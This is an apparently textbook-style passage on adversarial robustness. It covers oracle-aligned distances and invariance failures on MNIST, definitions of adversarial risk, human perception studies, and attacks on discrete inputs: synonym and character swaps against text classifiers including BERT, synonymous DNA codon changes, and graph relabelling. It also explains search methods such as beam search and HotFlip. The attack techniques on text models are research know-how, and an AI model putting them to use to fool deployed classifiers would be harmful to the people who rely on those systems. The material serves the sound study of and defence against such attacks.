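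Let ε* be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that the oracle puts in a different class. If the distance is misaligned at x, there is also an image of the original class that lies further away than ε*. Now train a network to give the same answer throughout a ball of radius ε around x:

- If ε is smaller than ε*, the more distant image of the same class lies outside the ball. Nothing in the training goal prevents the network from misclassifying it.
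- If ε is larger than ε*, the ball contains an image of another class. A network that meets the training goal must misclassify that image.

Choosing a separate radius for each image doesn't help, since the argument already concerns one image. The argument shows that constancy in a ball is the wrong goal if we want a classifier that agrees with the oracle everywhere. It doesn't show that every network has to make one mistake or the other, since the oracle itself, treated as a classifier, makes neither.

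They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, a classifier can store one labelled example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest one. By the definition of alignment, that label is always correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same predicted label and 1 otherwise.

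The proof depends on a very strict definition, under which every "3" must be closer to every other "3" than to any other digit. It doesn't rule out a distance that works only for small changes to real images, which would still be useful.

### Digits that changed for people but not for networks

To find out whether robust networks have this problem, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test images and tried to turn each into another digit with as small a change as possible. For each image, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits, then picked the closest match. They then made the original more like this match in one of two ways. Under the L-infinity limit, they moved every pixel towards the match by up to 0.3 or 0.4. Under the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, they copied over only the patches that mattered, changing about 26 pixels on average. One member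 of the team also edited 50 test images by hand.

Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The last two columns show how often a network gave the successfully altered images that new label.

| Automated change | Successful | Ordinary network agreed | Network trained against L-infinity 0.3 agreed |
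|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| L-infinity 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| L-infinity 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The percentages for the networks come from a few dozen images at most, but the ordinary network did better in every row. It also did better than the four other defended networks in the study. In a further test, networks agreed with people less as the training radius grew, and even those trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

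In the most striking case, a network's developers had proved that it gives the original label throughout a ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test images. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated images at that radius, as the proof would lead us to expect. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them (the paper's introduction gives 60%), and on 12% of the images edited by hand. People had switched labels on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the edited ones. The network's labels hardly changed, so it agreed with people about as often as they kept the original label.

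The proof behind the certificate is correct, but the radius was too large for it to be desirable that the prediction never changes. At a radius of 0.4, blank pixels can darken to 0.4 and fully inked pixels can fade to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast. At 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey.

Of these 100 test images, 21 had a recognisable image of another digit within 0.3, so balls of radius 0.3 are not always safe, even though the distances between MNIST classes given earlier suggest that they are. The dataset doesn't contain those images, because its digits are clean, centred and nearly black and white.

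The same tidiness helps explain how a network can be so unresponsive and still score well on ordinary tests. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than one half predicts an "8" fairly well, and this pattern withstands L-infinity changes of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues call such patterns overly robust features. Suppose the sign of one number, either 0.5 or −0.5, decides the correct label, and a second number, either 1 or −1, has the same sign in nearly all the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate and resists any change smaller than 1. But changing the first number by just over 0.5 can flip its sign, and so the correct label, without affecting the classifier's output. Overly robust features are the opposite of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made the robust networks agree with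 people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### From digits to photographs

For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues argue from examples rather than a human study. In one, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size is invisible, but a network that ignored every change of that size would also ignore the pineapple. They also cite work in which L-infinity changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and a pattern of size 16/255 that made a cat look like a shower curtain.

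These changes are all much larger than the usual benchmarks allow. The CIFAR-10 radius is 8/255, and the ImageNet radius of 4/255 permits an L2 change of at most about 6. The high failure rates on digits came from radii of 0.3 and 0.4, or roughly 77/255 and 102/255, so we shouldn't assume they hold for photographs.

Still, evidence suggests that the CIFAR-10 radius is already too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 of their altered images, about 7% of the test set, no longer clearly showed the original class. A network that kept the original label on all 727 would score higher on the benchmark, but some of that gain would come from excessive invariance. So the trade-off probably affects a small minority of photographs at the usual radius.

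### Three definitions of failure

Whether an altered image counts as a failure depends on what we compare the network's new answer with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions in the literature. Write h for the network, c for the correct answer, x for the original and x′ for the altered version:

- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) ≠ h(x)
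- **Disagreement with the original label:** h(x′) ≠ c(x)
- **Disagreement with the oracle on the new input:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

All three definitions agree if the network classified the original correctly and the change doesn't alter the correct answer. Most research on images assumes both conditions. Three changes to a badly written "3" that the network misreads as an "8" show how the definitions can differ.

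| Alteration | People read | Network answers | Changed prediction? | Differs from original label? | Differs from oracle now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3 | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strokes joined into loops | 8 | 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Redrawn as a "5" | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

Each definition disagrees with the other two in one row. In the first row, the network makes a mistake, and only the changed-prediction definition doesn't count it as a failure. In the second row, the network is now right, but the original-label definition still counts a failure; the other two don't. In the last row, the network has followed the redrawing correctly, but only the comparison with the oracle counts its answer as correct.

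In an invariance failure, somebody redraws a correctly classified "3" as a "5", and the network still outputs "3". This is a failure under the third definition but not the first two. Researchers normally measure robust accuracy against the original label, which gives the certified MNIST network a score of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. Under the third definition, the hand-edited images suggest that its score is at most about 12%.

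The gap can be large even without images. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output "yes" only if every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 2 bits, and a program has learned a rule that lists those 2 and 18 others. On random inputs, changing the program's answer takes about 10 bit changes on average, so the program looks robust. But 3 changes are always enough to make it wrong. Setting the 2 true bits to 1 makes the correct answer "yes", but the program still outputs "no" unless the other 18 bits are all 1. If they are, setting one of them to 0 makes the program's answer wrong.

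Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third definition in general, because it is the only one that guarantees an actual mistake. It also takes the most work, since somebody has to supply the correct answer for every altered input. The original label is a reasonable substitute if the perturbation set is small enough, but the digit experiment shows that researchers can badly misjudge whether it is.

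### Are people a fixed oracle?

The third definition assumes that the oracle gives one answer per image, but a person's answer can depend on how long they look. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) adapted vision models to imitate the first stages of human vision, then made adversarial images that transferred strongly between the models. The images influenced the answers of people who saw them only briefly. Diochnos and colleagues comment that these images are confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer. The result shows that people who look only briefly share some of the networks' weaknesses, but not that a careful viewer would make the same mistakes.

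*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* presents a more serious challenge.

In the study, published in 2023, small image changes designed with networks trained to resist attack strongly altered which category people saw, while changes designed with ordinary networks did not. The researchers call the altered images "wormholes" because a small change in pixels takes a person from seeing one category to seeing a very different one. They regard their results as a lower bound, since their networks only approximate human vision and may miss other changes that would work.

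This weakens the argument from human vision in the section on high dimensions, because researchers had mostly tested people on changes designed for ordinary networks. It also means that an attack on a robust network can produce an image that people would relabel. If the network changes its answer on such an image, the usual benchmark counts this as an error, even though the new answer may be correct.

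People also disagree with one another, as they did in Reznik and colleagues' study. No label reached the required 70% agreement for some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered. Those digits have no correct answer for a network to preserve or follow, so neither a sensitivity failure nor an invariance failure is possible.

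## What counts as a counterexample when inputs are discrete

Researchers can usually alter a photograph so slightly that its original label clearly still applies. They can't do this with text, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces one symbol, and even that can change the meaning, as when "not guilty" becomes "now guilty". DNA sequences and graphs have the same problem, since nobody can change a nucleotide slightly or add a fraction of a link. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes should preserve the correct answer before they can call an input a counterexample.

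### Why smoothness rules out so little

Suppose a model gives every text a score between 0 and 1, and the distance between two texts is the number of edits that separate them. Two different texts are then at least 1 apart, and their scores differ by at most 1. The ratio of output change to input change is therefore at most 1, so every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, even one that assigns scores at random. Every such model is also continuous, because different texts can't be arbitrarily close together.

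A smaller constant does rule something out. If it is 0.1, the score needs at least ten edits to get from 0 to 1.

Digital images are discrete too, since an 8-bit pixel has only 256 possible values. But these values are ordered, and a pixel can go from black to white in 255 barely visible steps. An attacker can therefore treat pixel values as continuous and round them at the end. Rounding moves each pixel by at most half a step, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows a change of eight steps, so rounding has little effect on the attack.

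The numbering of tokens is arbitrary, so token 501 in a vocabulary is no more like token 500 than like token 9,000. A network's scores usually vary continuously with its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, but hardly any point between the vectors for "good" and "bad" represents a token. If an attacker moves a vector slightly and rounds to the nearest token, the result is usually the original token. A twenty-word sentence also has only twenty words to replace, so an attack needs a few large changes, whereas an image attack can combine thousands of tiny ones.

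### Substitutes for the norm ball

The closest analogue of a norm is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that this distance satisfies all the axioms of a metric, but that the usual Lipschitz constant doesn't directly apply to text. Levenshtein distance measures differences in spelling, so "not" and "now" are only 1 apart, while a faithful paraphrase may be fifty edits away.

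Choosing replacement words from a list of synonyms preserves meaning better, but a word can have several senses, and a synonym for one may not fit another. *AdvExpander* (2020) cites an attack that replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised".

An attack can also compare whole sentences. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the attack accepts a change if the angle between the two vectors is small enough. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports that the scores of one widely used encoder had a correlation of 0.782 with the reference scores on a standard test of sentence similarity, which leaves room for many mistakes.

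Even a perfect measure of meaning wouldn't always show whether a changed input should keep its label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern English from early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label.

In some fields, an exact rule can replace the measure of similarity, such as whether two DNA sequences encode the same protein or whether two drawings show the same graph. The rule divides the inputs into equivalence classes, and the attacker may use any input in the same class as the original. The rule may still ignore something that matters to the task.

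### Certificates for edited text

Once a distance between texts is defined, the margin argument for continuous inputs also works for text. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, bound how much one edit can change the gap g between the scores of the chosen class and a rival class. If the gap changes by at most G per edit, the answer can't change in fewer than g/G edits. For example, if g = 2.5 and G = 1, the answer is certified against up to two edits.

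They calculate G by multiplying the constants of the layers, as Szegedy's team did for AlexNet. Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors, and the number of vectors depends on the text, so they need a distance between such sequences. Their distance is the smallest total over all ways of aligning the two sequences, where each matched pair adds the length of the difference between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its own length. If each vector has a single 1 that marks a character, and length means the largest coordinate, this is exactly the Levenshtein distance.

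Dividing each layer's output by its constant during training keeps G at or below 1. This is a real restriction because the scores aren't confined to the range from 0 to 1. They sum contributions from every position in the text, so the gap can exceed 2, which is necessary to certify two edits.

For each dataset, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at two edits. AG-News contains news items sorted by topic, and SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews. The Fake-News figures cover only 50 articles.

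| Dataset | Unaltered | One edit, exact | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 46.47% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 26.11% | 1.83% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 52.20% | 6.80% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 79.33% | 75.33% |

The exact figures come from trying every text within one edit of the input, which is possible only because the inputs are discrete. A single input can have up to 85,686 such texts, and checking them took about 29 seconds per AG-News item. Two edits can produce billions of texts. The certificate takes about a hundredth of a second at any distance, but on AG-News it fails to certify more than a third of the items that are robust to one edit.

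It also lowers accuracy a lot. On SST-2, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy and no certificates, while the restricted networks scored between 63% and 67%. These networks have a single convolutional layer. The method doesn't cover transformers, which have no global Lipschitz constant and usually take text as tokens of several letters, so one typing error can change more than one token.

### Synonymous changes to DNA

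Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, proposed one definition for all discrete inputs. An input x′ is a synonymous adversarial example for x if

f(x′) = y′ and d(x, x′) ≤ γ

where y′ is a wrong class that the attacker wants, d is a distance chosen for the subject, and γ is a limit. The definition allows several distances at once, each with its own limit. If d is an ordinary norm, this is the usual definition for images. For exact equivalence, d is 0 between equivalent inputs and infinite between all others, and γ is 0.

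Their main new application was DNA. Cells read a coding sequence three nucleotides at a time. Each triplet, or codon, stands for an amino acid or a stop signal. There are 64 codons but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. For example, GCA, GCC, GCG and GCT all stand for alanine, so replacing one with another leaves the protein unchanged.

Kuleshov and colleagues trained models to distinguish real mouse exons (segments of genes) from copies with half the nucleotides randomly changed. They used 100,000 sequences for training and 10,000 for testing, each up to 400 nucleotides long. They then searched, one replacement at a time, for synonymous changes that would make the models misclassify sequences.

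| Model | Unaltered | After synonymous changes | Nucleotides changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, which reads the sequence in order | 94.6% | 8.9% | 9–10% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% | 8.0% | 9–10% |
| Naive Bayes, a linear classifier | 88.5% | 8.7% | about 5% |

Adversarial training with small changes to the LSTM's embeddings raised its accuracy under attack to 33.9%, with no loss on unaltered sequences.

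### Does an unchanged protein fix the label?

Synonymous changes can't alter which protein a sequence encodes, but the models had to recognise real mouse exons. A real exon with a tenth of its nucleotides replaced is probably no longer a sequence that occurs in any mouse. It isn't a half-randomised copy either, so neither training category covers it.

Codon choice can also carry information. Species use synonymous codons unequally, and some synonymous changes affect how a cell splices or translates a gene. A model that treats unusual codons as a sign of randomisation is using relevant evidence, so some of its new answers about real exons are debatable.

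The randomised copies are a clearer case. If the two classes were equally large, an overall accuracy of 8.9% means the LSTM accepted at least 82% of the altered copies as real. A sequence of 400 nucleotides has 133 codons, and three of the 64 possible codons are stop signals, so randomly changing half the nucleotides introduces about five stop signals. Synonymous changes can't remove them, so the sequence still can't encode a complete protein, and accepting it is a genuine error.

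The same fact suggests a remedy, which is to translate the DNA into amino acids before classifying it. The classifier would then give the same output for every synonymous version, and it could still detect the stop signals. But the translation requires knowing where the codons begin, and it discards any information in the choice of codons.

### Relabelling the nodes of a graph

Two graphs are equivalent if they are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in how their nodes are numbered. Kuleshov and colleagues trained small graph networks to classify graphs from three bioinformatics datasets, then searched for renumberings that lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell from 40.6% to 11.9% on ENZYMES, from 65.4% to 30.1% on PROTEINS and from 68.9% to 21.2% on NCI1.

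This is surprising because renumbering the nodes shouldn't affect a standard graph network. The network calculates a value for each node by combining the values of its neighbours, then adds or averages the values of all nodes. Renumbering changes the order of these values but not their sum or average. Apart from rounding errors, the network is invariant to renumbering, so no search could have lowered its accuracy.

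These networks may have failed because their final step depended on the order of the nodes, for instance by having a separate weight for each position. Kuleshov and colleagues don't describe that step. If it did depend on the order, the failures would be genuine, but replacing it with a sum or an average would eliminate them.

Alternatively, the search may have changed the graphs. Programs usually store a graph as a table with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are linked. Renumbering the nodes means reordering the rows and columns in the same way, but Kuleshov and colleagues describe their change as a permutation of the rows. For example, if three nodes form a line, 1–2–3, swapping the first two rows but not the columns gives node 1 a link to itself and a one-way link to node 3. The result is a different graph, for which a different answer may be correct. Until we know which explanation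 is right, we can conclude little about graph networks in general from these figures.

### Reviews, spam and fake news

For text, Kuleshov and colleagues combined several of the substitutes. Their search could replace a word only with one of the 20 closest words, measured by word vectors designed to place synonyms near each other, and only if both words were the same part of speech. The average word vector of the altered text also had to stay close to that of the original. For reviews and news, the altered text had to be about as probable as the original under a simple language model.

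The table gives accuracy for the LSTM and for people who classified 100 texts per task in both versions. The search changed about 10% of the words.

| Task | LSTM, unaltered | LSTM, random changes | LSTM, under attack | People, unaltered | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% | 87% | 93% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.7% | 94.5% | 33.2% | 93% | 87% |
| Fake news | 93.1% | 94.6% | 30.0% | 64% | 58% |

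As with images, random changes did almost no harm. The differences between people's scores on the two versions are small enough to be chance, which suggests that most of the labels are still correct. However, people are poor judges of fake news, since they misjudged more than a third of the original articles. Some replacements also changed facts, such as "republican Trump" to "republican Obama". This can make a true article false, in which case the classifier should change its answer.

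### Misleading words by chance

Kuleshov and colleagues attribute many of these failures to words that appear mostly in one class by chance. In a balanced collection of positive and negative reviews, a word that has nothing to do with sentiment and occurs in five reviews has a 1/32 chance of appearing only in positive ones and the same chance of appearing only in negative ones. It therefore falls wholly in one class with probability 1/16. Among 20,000 such words, about 1,250 will look like perfect evidence for one class or the other.

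An attacker can replace words with synonyms that happen to be more common in the other class. Suppose "certainly" is equally common in both classes, while "definitely" is twice as common in positive reviews. Naive Bayes weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive reviews to its frequency in negative ones, so swapping "certainly" for "definitely" adds log 2, or 0.69, to the score for "positive". If a review is classified as negative by a margin of 3, five such swaps change the classification to positive.

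Such swaps are easy to find when a word has many synonyms. If a word has 20 synonyms that each occur in five reviews, the probability that at least one occurs only in positive reviews is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47%.

Their general result covers a vocabulary with V uninformative words, each making up at most a share p of the D words in the collection. The expected number whose log frequency ratio exceeds a threshold γ is at least

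V·(1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)·(1/p − 1)

For 20,000 words that each occur about ten times in a million, and a threshold of log 2, the bound is about 280. This is cautious because the proof uses only half the value it derives for σ. The full value gives about 2,700.

The arithmetic is sound and explains some of the evidence, but not the naive Bayes result on DNA. That model used only 256 features, the counts of all possible strings of four nucleotides. If the 100,000 training sequences averaged 150 nucleotides, each string would occur more than 50,000 times, and its frequency would rarely differ between the classes by more than about 2% by chance. The model must have relied mostly on real statistical differences between exons and randomised copies, so its failures are more like those caused by the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

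More data should also reduce chance correlations. The Yelp training set has about 100 times as many texts as the fake-news set, yet the LSTM did nearly as badly on it under attack. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. A better test would be to train two models on separate halves of the same dataset, as Szegedy and colleagues did with digits. If the correlations arise by chance, words that mislead one model should mostly fail to mislead the other.

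Kuleshov and colleagues name other causes. A word may have several meanings that point to different classes, or it may really be more common in one class. After turning words into vectors, the network can also have the same weaknesses as an image classifier.

### How often the meaning changed

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below the required 4. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, but many readers would also consider the altered review negative.

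They then tightened TextFooler's limits until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the text's meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9 and used a grammar checker to reject any change that introduced an error. Against BERT, a text transformer, the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Most of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from loose limits, but some clear failures remained. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT classify the review as positive. The low success rate also applies only to the few replacements the strict limits allow. Morris and colleagues didn't test rewriting whole sentences, which gives an attacker many more options.

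A change in meaning doesn't always change the label. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks were positive or negative. People's answers differed from the original label for 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

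| Texts | Labelled as in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.78% |
| Kuleshov's attack, earlier version | 86.8% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.86% |
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |

When people judged the sentiment of reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, which use language models to choose new words, they did little better than guessing, so a large share of those supposed counterexamples may not be errors. They did not do significantly worse on TextFooler's reviews than on unaltered ones, even though its changes were rated poorly for preserving meaning, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still sound negative.

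In other tasks, a slight shift in meaning is more likely to change the correct answer. *AdvExpander* reports that people's accuracy on TextFooler's examples fell to 71.5% when they had to judge whether two questions ask the same thing, mostly because of bad synonyms. For TextFooler's own evaluation in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), two judges rated sentences as similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because the sentences share most of their words, even if their meanings differ.

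### Graphs with a known correct answer

People can judge an altered sentence by reading it, but they can't tell by looking at a graph of a thousand nodes whether a new link should change the class of one node. Researchers who attack classifiers that label nodes usually allow a fixed number of added or removed links and assume that the correct class stays the same.

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on artificial graphs. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Any two nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63%, and any two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, so a node has about four links on average. Each node also has numerical features that differ somewhat between the classes. Because the process that generates the graphs is known, an optimal classifier can calculate the most likely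 class of any node before and after a change, and the paper uses this class as the correct answer.

A link to a node of class A multiplies the odds of class A by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2, and a link to class B divides them by 4.2. Ignoring its features, a node with three links to A and one to B has odds of about 18 to 1 in favour of A. If an attacker adds three links to B, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favour of B. The new links are real evidence for B rather than a disguise.

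The table shows how often adding links to the other class changed the most likely class. The columns differ in how informative the features are, measured by the optimal classifier's accuracy without using links.

| Added links | Features alone 50.8% | Features alone 68.4% | Features alone 83.4% | Features alone 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
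| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node had | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| Two more than the node had | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

Studies in this area often let an attacker change up to two more links than the node has. Where links matter to the task, that budget lets the attacker change the correct answer for nearly every node. A budget of one link allows this for far fewer nodes, but still for some.

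Gosch and colleagues call invariance failures over-robustness. To measure it, they count how many link changes a classifier withstands, then calculate what share of this robustness lies beyond the point where the most likely class changes. With weakly informative features and a budget equal to the node's number of links, the share for a standard graph network was 30.3% under a weak attack, which links the node to members of the other class with similar features. Under a stronger attack designed to fool graph networks, the share was 11.4%.

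Label propagation passes the known labels of training nodes along the links. Combining it with the standard graph network reduced the network's over-robustness under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering its accuracy.

Gosch and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cora-ML, a real citation network of machine-learning papers. Among papers with a single link, the typical classification stayed the same after more than ten changes to the links. That looks like over-robustness, but it can't be confirmed because nobody knows the process that generates citations, so there is no optimal classifier to compare against.

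## Searching for counterexamples among discrete inputs

Even when researchers agree on which changes should keep a text's label, they have to find one that makes the model fail, and there are usually too many to try them all. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each word has 10 acceptable substitutes. There are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to change one word. There are 1,140 ways to pick three words and 10³ ways to replace them, or 1.14 million three-word changes. If any number of words may change, each position has 11 options, so the sentence has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A computer that ran the model 1,000 times a second would finish the one-word changes in a fifth of a second and the three-word changes in 19 minutes, but it would need about 21 billion years to try every version.

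No known method always finds the best change to a discrete input in reasonable time. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding this change is NP-hard even for some classifiers with a convex score. Practical methods therefore test a small share of the possible versions of an input, so they can miss errors.

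### Exhaustive, greedy and beam search

A toy sentiment classifier shows how the methods differ. It reads the phrase "a good film", in which "good" can become "fine" or "decent" and "film" can become "movie" or "picture". The classifier represents each word by a single number, x for the adjective and y for the noun, and calculates

s = 1 + 0.4x − 0.1y − 6·max(0, x + y − 1.2)

It labels the phrase positive if s is above zero. The table gives each word's number in brackets and the score of every version.

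| | film (0) | movie (1) | picture (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **good (0)** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| **fine (1)** | 1.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| **decent (−1)** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

"A fine movie" is still praise, so its negative score is an error. Exhaustive search finds this error by trying all nine versions. If the search finds no error, that proves none exists. Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained exact figures for single edits this way.

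Greedy search makes the best single change, keeps it and looks for the next one. It first picks "a decent film", which has the lowest score of the four one-word changes. From there, the best phrase it can reach is "a decent movie", which scores 0.5, so the search fails.

Beam search keeps several candidates at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps "a decent film" and "a good movie", and reaches "a fine movie" from the second. In the 20-word example, a greedy search for three changes runs the model 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 times, and a beam of ten takes 3,900 runs, both far fewer than the 1.14 million needed for an exhaustive search.

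Kuleshov and colleagues used the same beam search for all their attacks, including those on DNA and graphs, and changed only the distance and the list of allowed replacements. At each step, the search discards any result too far from the original.

### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search fails on the toy classifier because two changes do far more together than separately. If that never happens, greedy search can't do too badly. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that an attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if adding a word i to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside it:

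f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B) whenever A is contained in B and i is not in B

The toy classifier violates this. If we take −s as the score for "negative", allowing the noun to change raises the highest achievable score by 0.1 when the adjective is fixed, but by 4.1 when the adjective can change too.

For a submodular f, greedy search over m words achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain that any m words allow. Because of diminishing returns, at each step at least one word in the best set of m words would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap to that largest gain. The greedy choice is at least as good, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

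The guarantee concerns the gain in score, so greedy search can still miss an error. But it also puts an upper bound on the gain that any search could achieve. Suppose the wrong class needs a gain of 7 to win. If greedy search gains only 4, the best possible gain is at most 4/0.632 = 6.3, so no counterexample exists within the allowed changes. If it gains 5, the bound is 7.9, so a counterexample may still exist.

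Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of network, under strict premises:

- **A simplified convolutional network.** It has no dropout or softmax, its windows of words don't overlap, and its final weights are never negative. The attacker may use only replacements that don't lower the response of any filter.
- **A recurrent network with a single hidden number.** The weight that carries this number from one word to the next is positive, and so is the output weight. The activation function never decreases and is concave, so its slope never increases.

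Most networks in use don't satisfy these premises. ReLU isn't concave, and tanh is concave only for positive inputs. The LSTM that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units, and their convolutional network used dropout.

The 63% figure also doesn't strictly apply to the usual greedy search, which fixes each replacement as it goes instead of calculating f(S). Calculating f(S) means finding the best combination of replacements for all the words in S, which can take 161,051 runs for five words with ten substitutes each. The theorem helps explain why greedy search often works, but it offers little assurance about a real text classifier.

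### Estimating swaps from a gradient

Running the model on every possible swap is slow when any token in a large vocabulary can be a replacement. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated the effect of each swap from the gradient instead. If a token's vector changes from e_a to e_b, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector at that position, the loss changes by approximately

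(e_b − e_a)·g

This first-order estimate treats the loss as linear between the two vectors. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that one backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces a separate run of the model for every possible swap. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single backward pass is enough to rank a million swaps.

In the toy classifier, the gradient of s at "a good film" is 0.4 for the adjective and −0.1 for the noun. Replacing "good" with "decent" lowers x by 1, so the estimated change in s is −0.4. This estimate and those for the other three one-word changes are exact.

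Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them by topic. They let the search alter up to 10% of the characters and rejected any change that produced another word in the vocabulary, since that could change the meaning. With a beam of ten, the search made the network misclassify more than 90% of the articles, each with at least 90% confidence. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence. A single change, from "mood" to "mooP", moved an article about Soweto from "World" to "Science/Technology". People classified the altered articles almost as well as the originals (median accuracy of 85.71% versus 87.49%).

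Changing a classification by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similar vector to the original word and the same part of speech, and they excluded common words such as "the". With one or two swaps, they changed the classification of only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

### Where the estimate fails

The gradient describes the loss only near the current input. A PGD step moves a pixel by perhaps 2/255 before the program recalculates the gradient, but a word swap covers the whole distance between the two words' vectors at once. For a smooth function, the error of a first-order estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a jump ten times as long has about a hundred times the error. Lei and colleagues add that the vectors of synonyms may lie far apart, and that ReLU units make the slope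 change abruptly.

In the toy classifier, the gradient at "a good movie" is the same as before, because x + y − 1.2 is −0.2 and the max is 0. The estimated effect of "fine" is therefore to raise the score by 0.4, but it actually lowers the score by 4.4. A beam search that used only the estimates would rank "decent" above "fine" and miss the error.

The usual remedy is to use the estimates to make a shortlist of swaps, then run the model on each one. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes a version of HotFlip that does this, which requires many more model runs. Running the model rules out swaps that only looked harmful, but it still misses any harmful swap left off the shortlist, as would happen here if the shortlist held only one adjective.

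Lei and colleagues compared three search methods on a convolutional network that reads whole words. Their own method uses the gradient only to choose which five words to change next, then runs the model on combinations of replacements for them. The table shows how often each method succeeded when it could replace up to 20% of the words.

| Search method | Fake news | Spam | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
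| Greedy, with a model run for every swap | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient estimates alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Gradient picks the words, model runs pick the replacements | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

Gradient estimates alone took about a seventh as long as greedy search, and the combined method took about a quarter as long. However, the combined method's lead over greedy search may be partly due to the test conditions. The network used dropout during the attack, so its scores varied randomly from run to run. Lei and colleagues point out that this noise could hide the effect of one replacement, whereas the effect of changing five words at once was easier to detect.

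### Points between words

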